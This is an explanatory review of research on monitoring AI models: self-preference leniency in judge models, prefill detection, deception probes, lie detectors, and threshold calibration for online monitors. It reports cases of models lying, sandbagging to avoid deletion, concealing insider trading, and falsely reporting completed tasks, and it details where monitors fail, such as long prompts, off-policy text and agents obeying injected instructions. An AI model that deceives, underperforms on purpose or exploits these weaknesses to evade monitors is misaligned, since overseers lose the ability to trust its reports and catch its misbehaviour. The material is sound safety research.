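In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a fresh context, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, because the ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones.

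The effect could also be large on safety questions. In another experiment, the group used hidden code comments to tell the model to write something insecure, and kept only the cases where it complied. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve this insecure code when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Equally large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task, and letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce it.

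Stating who wrote the text mattered much less than where it appeared. In a fresh context, telling the judge that it or another model had written some insecure code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. GPT-5 also showed little leniency towards its own broken fixes in a fresh context. This seems to conflict with its ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, where the judge also saw each output in a new prompt, but the tasks differed. The LiveCodeBench judges decided whether a program would pass one particular test, while here GPT-5 gave each fix an overall rating. Moving text to a fresh context removes one source of leniency but may leave others.

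### Why tests on inserted text can miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, because they can label them once and reuse them. To test the previous-turn format, they use prefilling, which means inserting each example into the conversation as though the model had written it.

The bias is usually strongest when the model wrote the text itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 in both formats that presented the fixes as Claude's own. That comparison changes the monitor as well as the author. But when Khullar and colleagues had many models rate their own and one another's code, the gap between formats was again largest when a model rated its own. A test on inserted text can therefore make the previous-turn format look as reliable as a fresh context.

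The test can also lead developers to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose broken fixes from other models score 3 out of 10 on average, and developers block everything that scores below 5. If the model's own broken fixes average 5 in the same format, roughly half will get through. Inserted text does not always hide the bias, however. The group still found sizeable shifts in a set of computer-use tasks where none of the actions came from the model rating them.

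### Whether models notice inserted text

A model might respond differently to inserted text because it is somehow unlike the model's own writing. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell that text was inserted. They wrote 1,527 harmless preference questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings.

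They then inserted text arguing for the option that the model normally rejected, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. After the model had continued, they asked it to say in one line whether any of its text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were. It flagged none of the unaltered conversations.

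Opus 4.5 did much better when it could reason before answering, but partly because of a flaw in the set-up. The API did not let the group edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply. Opus 4.5 mentioned unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging these cases, mainly the visible tag around the reasoning.

The group separately measured whether the model abandoned the inserted position and returned to its usual preference. Opus 4.5 did so in 48.6% of cases when the insertion was in its reasoning, often without flagging anything. Across models, flagging and returning were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08).

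The two responses also depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the insertion without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose by a factor of 4.7, but the rephrasing had little effect on whether Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference. When the insertion argued against that preference instead of for it, the odds of returning rose by a factor of 32, and the odds of flagging by a factor of only 1.7. Unfamiliar style would tend to raise a text's surprisal, so a property that affects likelihood scores may also help a model identify text it did not write. However, rephrasing made no difference to how often Gemini 3 Flash flagged an insertion.

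This matters for safety tests that insert the start of a harmful course of action and check whether the model continues it. A model may stop because it treats the earlier actions as someone else's, and developers would then overestimate how safely it behaves after its own mistakes. In one such test, Opus 4.5 labelled 88% of the inserted histories as not its own. There was no control, because the researchers could not easily get the model to produce comparable harmful histories itself. Opus 4.5 may have labelled them this way because the actions were bad, without detecting the insertion.

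Other results show that a model's answer about authorship can easily mislead. Gemini and GPT-5.2 models were more likely to claim authorship of successful programming attempts than of failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything in the same test, including most of its own successful attempts. Some of GPT-5.2's messages contained hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and removing the tags changed how often other models identified the messages as not their own.

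In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 was best at identifying the replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when simply told to continue the conversation, models almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Failing to mention a replacement is weak evidence that a model didn't notice it, since models in the preference test often changed course without flagging anything.

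Developers can avoid the problem for ordinary coding errors by testing a monitor on text that the monitored model wrote. This is harder for serious misbehaviour, because they may have few genuine examples and need inserted text to create the situation.

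## Probes and trained lie detectors on new kinds of text

A detector can also learn from labelled examples of lies or harmful text, instead of relying on likelihoods or a judge model's verdict. Developers usually train it on lies they wrote themselves or asked a model to tell, and hope it will recognise other kinds of lies.

### How a linear probe works

To find a linear probe's weights, developers record the activations at one layer of the model for a set of labelled texts. Each text becomes a list of numbers $h$, such as the average over the answer's tokens. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn the list into a probability:

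$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the model, so that deceptive examples get high probabilities and honest examples get low ones. The program then applies the trained $w$ and $b$ to the activations of each new text.

A simpler version, the mass-mean probe, skips the fitting. It is one of several types that Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared. Its weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

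$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{truthful}}$$

This version shows how a probe can mostly detect something other than lying. Suppose the activations have only two numbers. The first is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise. The second is 3 if the conversation opens with a roleplay instruction and 0 otherwise. If all the training lies come from roleplays and none of the honest answers do, the average activations are (1, 3) for lies and (0, 0) for honest answers, and the difference between them gives the weights (1, 3). The training lies then score 10 and the honest answers score 0, so a natural threshold is 5. With that threshold, the probe misses a lie outside a roleplay, which scores 1, and flags an honest answer inside one, which scores 9.

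A probe may also respond only to vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that in most collections of harmful requests, the harmful and harmless examples use visibly different words. A classifier given only the text does almost as well as a probe on these collections.

### Reading text that another model wrote

If a model rereads its own answer with exactly the same context, it computes the same activations as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding, so developers can save a conversation and run the probe later. If a different model reads the answer, the activations show how that model represents the text. They may reflect its own knowledge and any contradictions in the conversation, but they can't contain information that only the original model had, such as a hidden instruction or a fact from private training.

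One example is in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. For one part, they trained models to know a user's gender and told them to keep it secret. As Moustafa and colleagues explain, a response counts as a lie if the model denies knowing the gender after showing elsewhere that it does. Another model that reads only the denial cannot tell whether it is a lie.

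A probe's result can depend more on the context than on the answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test called AI Liar, in which the honest and deceptive examples have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. They must have used the system prompt's effect on the activations, so an overseer who receives only the answer could not repeat the result.

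Harmful content is usually visible in the text, so the activations of a model reading it may be enough to detect it. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained four probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, using 20,000 labelled answers from an existing collection. They tested the probes on Qwen2.5-32B's own answers to jailbreak prompts, then on text from two smaller models, which they fed through Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the probes with two monitors that read only the text. The table gives the AUROC for detecting harmful answers.

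| Monitor | Qwen2.5-32B's own text | Qwen2.5-1.5B's text | Qwen3-4B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Probe, highest window | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Probe, learned weights for tokens | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard, a guard model | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

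The window probe averages its score over every run of 16 tokens and takes the highest average:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=i}^{i+15}\left(w^{\top}h_t + b\right)$$

All four probes did worse on the other models' text, but so did the text monitors, which suggests that those answers were harder to classify. The window probe's performance fell about as much as Qwen3Guard's, so its drop may have little to do with who wrote the text. The other three probes' performance fell more than either text monitor's on both sets, even though for Qwen3-4B the probes also had the model's reasoning, which the text monitors did not have.

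A probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation, but it also loses this advantage on another model's text. On the model's own text, the window probe needed about 4.5 million operations per conversation, compared with 7 trillion for the fine-tuned text monitor. To probe text from elsewhere, the overseer must first run all of it through the 32-billion-parameter model.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on lies. Their agents carried out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, under pressures such as an official-looking notice or a failing tool. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted nothing because it had used up its query quota, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails. The group ran Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The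 probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. These lies are relatively easy for a model reading the transcript to detect, because the transcript contains the failed tool calls that contradict them.

Even so, at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with false claims. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These catch rates are rough because there were only 37 such transcripts. The false positive rates are per turn, while the catch rates are per transcript. Transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest transcripts of that length.

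### Successes with simple training data

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained them on Llama-3.3-70B with two simple sets of examples, one using instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other using short roleplays.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction method, which aims to capture the effect of an instruction to deceive. Developers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they insert the same statement as the model's answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", so the training text is off-policy. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the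 statement. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each answer, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes in more realistic situations, where Llama concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, or played a dishonest car salesman. The AUROC for separating honest from deceptive responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

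The probe generalised impressively from instructions and toy roleplays to insider trading. But the 1% false-positive rate applies to chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer in a conversation about fraud might set off the probe more often, since the group found that it sometimes responded to deception as a topic. They concluded that the probes were promising but too weak to be a robust defence.

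McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. In their conference abstract, which the ICML website lists as *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data, although they trained the probes only on synthetic conversations. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. High stakes are easier to detect in a text than lies, because the overseer does not need to establish what the writer believed.

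### Lies that the training examples did not resemble

Liars' Bench sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the world or the model itself. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using standard examples plus conversations containing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic probe at an early and a later layer. The last column is for probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

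| Lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The denials of dangerous knowledge usually got lower deception scores than the honest answers. Kretschmar and colleagues had already found an AUROC of 0.12 on this part with Llama-3.3-70B. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler explanation may be that the probe associates cautious replies with honesty. A false denial of dangerous knowledge looks much like a refusal, so such a probe would score it as less deceptive than an honest answer.

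More complex probes did not consistently improve results. Training on all the types of lie together was not the best choice for any of the four tests, so it did not produce a general lie detector either.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for a better general probe by changing the instructions in the training examples. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. They then tested them on ten collections of deceptive and honest responses:

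- With Apollo's default instructions, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689.
- The single probe that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032.
- Choosing the best specialised probe for each collection gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

The largest gain is somewhat inflated, because the group chose each specialised probe after seeing its test results. To check whether the gain was just luck, they chose the best probe on half of a collection and tested it on the other half. That probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so luck does not explain the whole gain. In another test using synthetic examples of 16 known types of deception, the matching probe beat the default one for 12 types. An overseer who knows which kind of lie to expect can therefore do better with a specialised probe.

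In one example, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out or play down information, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. Gemma answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classifies it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to whether an answer fits the role, and so flag a truthful answer when a spokesperson would be expected to lie.

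These results are much worse than Apollo's, and model size may be part of the reason. On deliberate underperformance, the default probe had an AUROC of only 0.518 with Gemma 2 9B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* reports at most 0.706 on a roleplay test where Apollo's probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.964, and it also gives scale as a plausible explanation. But a larger model isn't enough for good results, since the AUROC of 0.12 on Liars' Bench came from the same Llama model.

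### Information that the probe does not use

A probe could fail on a new kind of lie because the activations contain nothing useful, or because training picked the wrong features. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on roleplay lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three of Apollo's other situations. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it hid the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed.

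They then described the activations by the principal components of the roleplay activations, which are the directions in which those activations vary most. Probes trained on each new situation using only the first 100 components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain enough information to recognise the new lies.

A search through the components found small groups, of 8 to 15 on average, that worked well across situations. The probe still learned its weights from roleplay lies, but it could use only those components. Its AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. However, the search used labelled examples of the new lies to choose the components, so the result shows what is possible but does not help detect a kind of lie that nobody has seen.

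To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the roleplay examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and had it judge whether the contrast between them would also apply elsewhere. With the 19 components it rated best, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The original probe had relied heavily on components that did not transfer and seemed to encode surface features of the roleplays.

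### What the Gemini probes needed

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed account of probes in a commercial product, Google's Gemini, where the probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read what users write, so the text is always off-policy. Long prompts were the main difficulty. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, many of which were filled with computer code. Averaging activations over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, just as averaging in perplexity dilutes the signal from a few surprising tokens.

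An attention probe, which gives more weight to some tokens, still missed 88% of the long attacks. Another version, which used the highest-scoring token for each set of learned weights, missed almost none of them but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The group selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

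The group found that broad generalisation required not only a better design but also varied training data, including harmless questions about security and conversations that turn malicious over several turns. Even then, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that a model had rewritten as part of a story. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively.

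### Training detectors on models' own lies

Many lie detectors are trained on text that the model did not write (off-policy text), such as the inserted statements about whales. Perhaps they fail on new lies because they learn features of off-policy text. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, tested this by training detectors on lies that models had generated.

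They created 12 settings that pressure a model. In one, a chess-playing model reads that its developers will delete it if its rating gets too high, and it then picks a worse move. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Other settings involve giving false answers in a professional role, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion and denying abilities.

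A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so the group first asked the model each question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again while putting the model under pressure. When the two answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer and removed it if it was doubtful. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

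The group then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether the assistant had lied. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas training a probe does not. The group trained these detectors on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples in each training set, and tested them on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99.

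Neither more training nor combining more kinds of lies closed the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. How well a detector worked on a new type of lie depended on how similar that type was to one it had been trained on. A detector trained on denials of ability in one task also worked in the chess setting, where the model again appeared less able than it was. Detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to roleplay.

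So off-policy training data can't be the only reason lie detectors fail on new lies, though on-policy data might still help somewhat. Apollo's probes also show that a detector trained partly on inserted statements can work well in some new situations.

### Asking about "you" or about "the AI"

Before any fine-tuning, Hopkins and colleagues compared ways of asking a model about a lie. In one prompt they asked "Did you lie?", and in another they presented the conversation as a transcript and asked whether the assistant in it was lying. The transcript prompt worked better at every model size. This may be because a model playing a role avoids stepping out of it, and it can answer a question about somebody else without doing so. Judge models can also be lenient towards actions in their own turn, which may also contribute.

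The simplest versions of the two prompts differed in more than the pronoun. The "you" prompt asked for a single letter, A or B. The other let the model reason in a written explanation before giving a score from 1 to 100, which ranks the answers more finely. The group also tested both questions with detailed definitions of lying and room to reason. That comparison is fairer, though the formats still differed. An overseer has good reason to ask about "the assistant in this conversation", but the format may explain part of the advantage.

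### Why the trained detectors may have failed

One of three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, the star could determine the answer while a separate process produces the justification from the content of the question. The model would then be giving a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report a cause it can't detect. Some detectors did fail to flag these cases even after training on them. But this explanation doesn't account for failures on factual lies, where the model has already given the right answer in a neutral conversation. It also matters less for a detector that reads the transcript as an outsider, since the star appears in the text.

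Another explanation is that some of the "lies" are unintentional. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it because of how the user words the question. A detector trained on such examples would learn to recognise agreement with the user. In support of this, 46% of the labels proved unstable when GPT-5 rechecked the cases in which models judged a statement differently because it appeared to be their own.

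Pressure may also change what the model represents as true. A model playing a company spokesperson might represent a product recall differently while in the role, so a conflict with its earlier answer would not prove a lie. A detector would then learn to spot a change of context. This explanation fits the detectors' failure to carry over from factual lies to roleplay. The group tested none of the three explanations directly, and different ones may apply to different settings.

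The labels are a problem for the whole study. GPT-5 changed about 25% of them when it checked them. A person also labelled small samples, mostly ten examples per category, and the share of labels that matched GPT-5's ranged from 60% in the games category to 100% in the category for agreeing with the user.

If half of the examples were labeled "lie" and a random quarter of all labels were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.75, about what the fine-tuned detectors scored on new types. But random errors at that rate would also have limited the score on familiar types, which reached 0.95. The labels that remained after the check must therefore have been much more accurate than that, or wrong in consistent ways that a detector could learn. Consistent errors would raise the score on familiar types and lower it on new ones, so some of the gap may come from the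 labels. Qwen3-235B's high scores suggest that most labels, at least for its own conversations, agreed with what a capable reader would conclude.

### When every lie has the same template

A detector can pass a test on new subjects and still have learned only surface features of its training examples. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two, with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six combinations. But every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the game. The two-number example at the start of this section has the same flaw.

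Nyoma later changed the template to a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes of a different kind, trained on one game and tested on the other, had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 when the model family changed too. So the probes detected something other than the wording of one template, though their scores were no longer perfect. Both games still included an instruction to deceive, which a model lying for its own reasons would not need.

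Likelihood scores can also depend on the surface features of a setting. The implicit reward, a likelihood ratio, failed in this way when Razin and colleagues reworded the responses. An ordinary perplexity score needs no labelled lies, so it can't learn a template from them, but it still depends on how predictable the text's style and format are to the scoring model. In both cases, a test that changes only the subject will miss the problem, so the test should also include lies in ordinary conversations and honest answers in roleplays.

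## Designing a monitor that reads another model's output

Anyone building a likelihood monitor has to choose a scoring model, a statistic, a stretch of text to score and a threshold. The choice of scoring model is limited because few companies let outsiders see the probabilities their models assign to supplied text.

### Who can compute the scores

To score another writer's text, an overseer needs an interface that accepts the text and returns the probability of each token in it. The usual commercial setting instead returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) could not get scores for supplied text from the closed models it tested. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave probabilities only for their own output, and the other closed interfaces gave no usable probabilities.

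Even probabilities for generated text are becoming harder to get. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 (23%) of the 710 working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, returned them. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never has. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) still lists Google's interface as supporting them, perhaps because the setting remains in the documentation. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for GPT-5 models: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

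Open-weight models don't have this restriction. vLLM, a widely used program for running them, has a setting called prompt_logprobs that returns a log-probability for every input token. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes the setting as an addition to the standard OpenAI-style interface. So a company can score text with its own models, but everyone else needs an open-weight model. If a leading closed model wrote the text, the open-weight scoring model will often be weaker than the writer, the arrangement Gorbett and Jana did not test.

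### Choosing the model, the statistic and the span

The next table lists the main decisions. The last column separates what researchers have tested from what is only an inference from related results.

| Choice | Reason | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model from another family | It shares fewer of the writer's errors | Different tokenisers rule out token-by-token comparison | Tested on exam questions, trivia and arithmetic |
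| Scoring model at least as strong as the writer | It may know facts the writer lacks | More compute, and often no access | Tested; a weaker scoring model is untested |
| Chat model to check answers, base model tuned on safe text to find unfamiliar ones | Each suits the text it must predict | The chat model also penalises unusual formats | Each tested alone, never against the other |
| Standardised score or ratio instead of raw likelihood | It removes part of the effect of how varied the text is | Full token distributions or a second model | Tested for authorship and unfamiliar text, not for finding errors |
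| Most surprising window instead of the whole text | A few odd tokens are not averaged away | More chances of a false alarm | Tested with probes; inferred for an outside model's likelihoods |
| Full prompt and tool results, shown as a transcript | The evidence of a lie may be outside the answer | Longer inputs and more private data | Tested with judge models; inferred for likelihoods |

Whether a stronger scoring model is worth its cost depends on the task. Using one made little difference on MMLU, but on TriviaQA Gorbett and Jana found an average AUROC of 0.78 for pairs of models with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. A company can therefore save money by using a model of similar size to check multiple-choice answers, but it should expect to pay for a better one to check answers to open-ended factual questions.

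They also tested the use that suits these scores best, which is deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model. If the weak model's accuracy is $a_w$, the strong model's is $a_s$, and passing on a share $c$ of the questions gives an accuracy of $a(c)$, the share of the gap recovered is

$$\mathrm{PGR}(c) = \frac{a(c) - a_w}{a_s - a_w}$$

Averaged over all values of $c$, cross-model perplexity recovered 0.803 of the gap on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K. Random selection scores 0.5 under Gorbett and Jana's formula, not 0 as they describe, because passing on a random 30% of questions, for example, recovers 30% of the gap. Sorting by perplexity was therefore much better than chance on MMLU's short answers and modestly better on GSM8K's worked solutions.

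Scoring only the final number of each GSM8K solution gave 0.665, compared with 0.682 for the whole solution in the same eight pairs. Ignoring the reasoning tokens therefore lowered the result only slightly. It also saves little compute if the reasoning stays in the context, because the scoring model still has to process it.

The dilution seen with both perplexity and probes is a reason to score long answers in windows. But windows can raise false alarms, because a rare surname or a typing error can be as surprising as a false date. The monitor also takes the highest window score, so the threshold has to allow for longer answers having more chances to cross it.

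### Setting a threshold by risk control

Risk control is a way of choosing a threshold from labelled examples so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it for monitors that check an answer while a model is still writing it. After each step $t$, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation, an outside model gives a score $s_t$, such as its probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The false alarm rate is

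$$R(\lambda) = \Pr(s_t < \lambda \text{ for some } t \mid \text{the output is safe})$$

A false alarm rate per output includes the effect of repeated checks, so it can be much higher than the rate per check. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40.1% over ten independent checks, since $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.401$. The rate would stay at 5% if the ten checks always agreed and reach 50% if their false alarms never coincided.

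To set the threshold, the overseer runs the monitor on $n$ outputs known to be safe and finds the share $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ that each possible threshold would flag. The chosen threshold is the largest one that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. The extra fraction treats the next, unseen output as one more false alarm. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag four of them, because $(4+1)/100$ is exactly 5%. With a limit of 1%, it may flag none.

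*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) sets risk-controlled thresholds on the mean surprisal of answer tokens in TriviaQA. The method needs only a score, so an overseer can use log-likelihood, which is surprisal with the sign reversed.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that flags too much. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version, which requires an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to be below $\epsilon$.

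Gao's calculation shows how much data a guarantee of this kind needs. Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at the most suspicious score among $m$ safe outputs. The true false alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ outputs happened to miss the most suspicious $\alpha$ share of safe traffic, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$,

$$m \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

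Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 safe outputs, none of which it flags. A 1% limit takes 299. The outputs have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. A threshold that meets the limit may still miss every unsafe output, because this test measures only false alarms.

### What the online monitor caught

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B wrote step-by-step solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to grade mathematical reasoning scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5's solutions were correct 90% of the time and Mistral-7B's 26%. For harmful content, the guard model Llama Guard scored conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. A second collection, FineHarm, was scored by a small model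 trained on it.

The simple thresholds kept false alarm rates within the chosen limits in all the tests. The comparison methods, called e-valuators, train a separate estimator for each step. In the mathematics test, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through. One e-valuator also exceeded the 5% and 10% false alarm limits on Mistral's solutions.

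The quality of the score mattered more than how the threshold was set. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs. With Llama Guard, they caught less than 80% of them.

Another comparison replaced the Qwen grader with Mistral's own token log-probabilities, which take almost no extra compute. The group scored each step by its lowest token log-probability, the most informative summary they found. With a false alarm limit of around 30%, this caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the grader caught more than 90%. The result shows that a well-calibrated threshold can't make up for a weak score, but Mistral was scoring its own text, so the comparison didn't test how well an outside model's likelihoods would do.

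An overseer can limit the share of harmful outputs missed instead of the share of harmless ones flagged. Schirmer and colleagues did this on the mathematics problems and kept misses within the limit, but with many false alarms. This approach requires labelled failures in the calibration set, so it cannot be calibrated for kinds of failure that nobody foresaw.

### When new traffic differs from the calibration data

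Every guarantee above assumes that the calibration outputs and the later ones come from the same distribution. Gao shows that false alarms can exceed the intended limit when they don't. In a test on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material an AI agent retrieves, Gao trained probes to predict whether the agent would obey them. The calibration and test cases involved different user tasks, and thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

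One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. A second benchmark had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few to set a valid threshold even for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false alarm rate of zero would look excellent if reported without its detection rate.

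Updates to the writer are a common cause of mismatch. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, changed the models and ran the old probes again. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

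Duan repaired the damaged probes without new labels by aligning the updated model's activations with the old ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. The information was still in the activations, but its direction had changed.

A likelihood monitor with a separate scoring model would fail in another way, though this is an inference that Duan's experiments don't test. After the writer is updated, the scoring model still gives any particular text the same score, but the writer produces different text, so the scores of its harmless answers shift. Suppose those scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% before the update. If the update raises the average by half a standard deviation, the monitor flags 3.4% of harmless answers. If the update lowers the average by the same amount, the monitor flags 0.2% and probably misses more harmful answers too, which is easier to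 overlook because people rarely complain about too few alarms.

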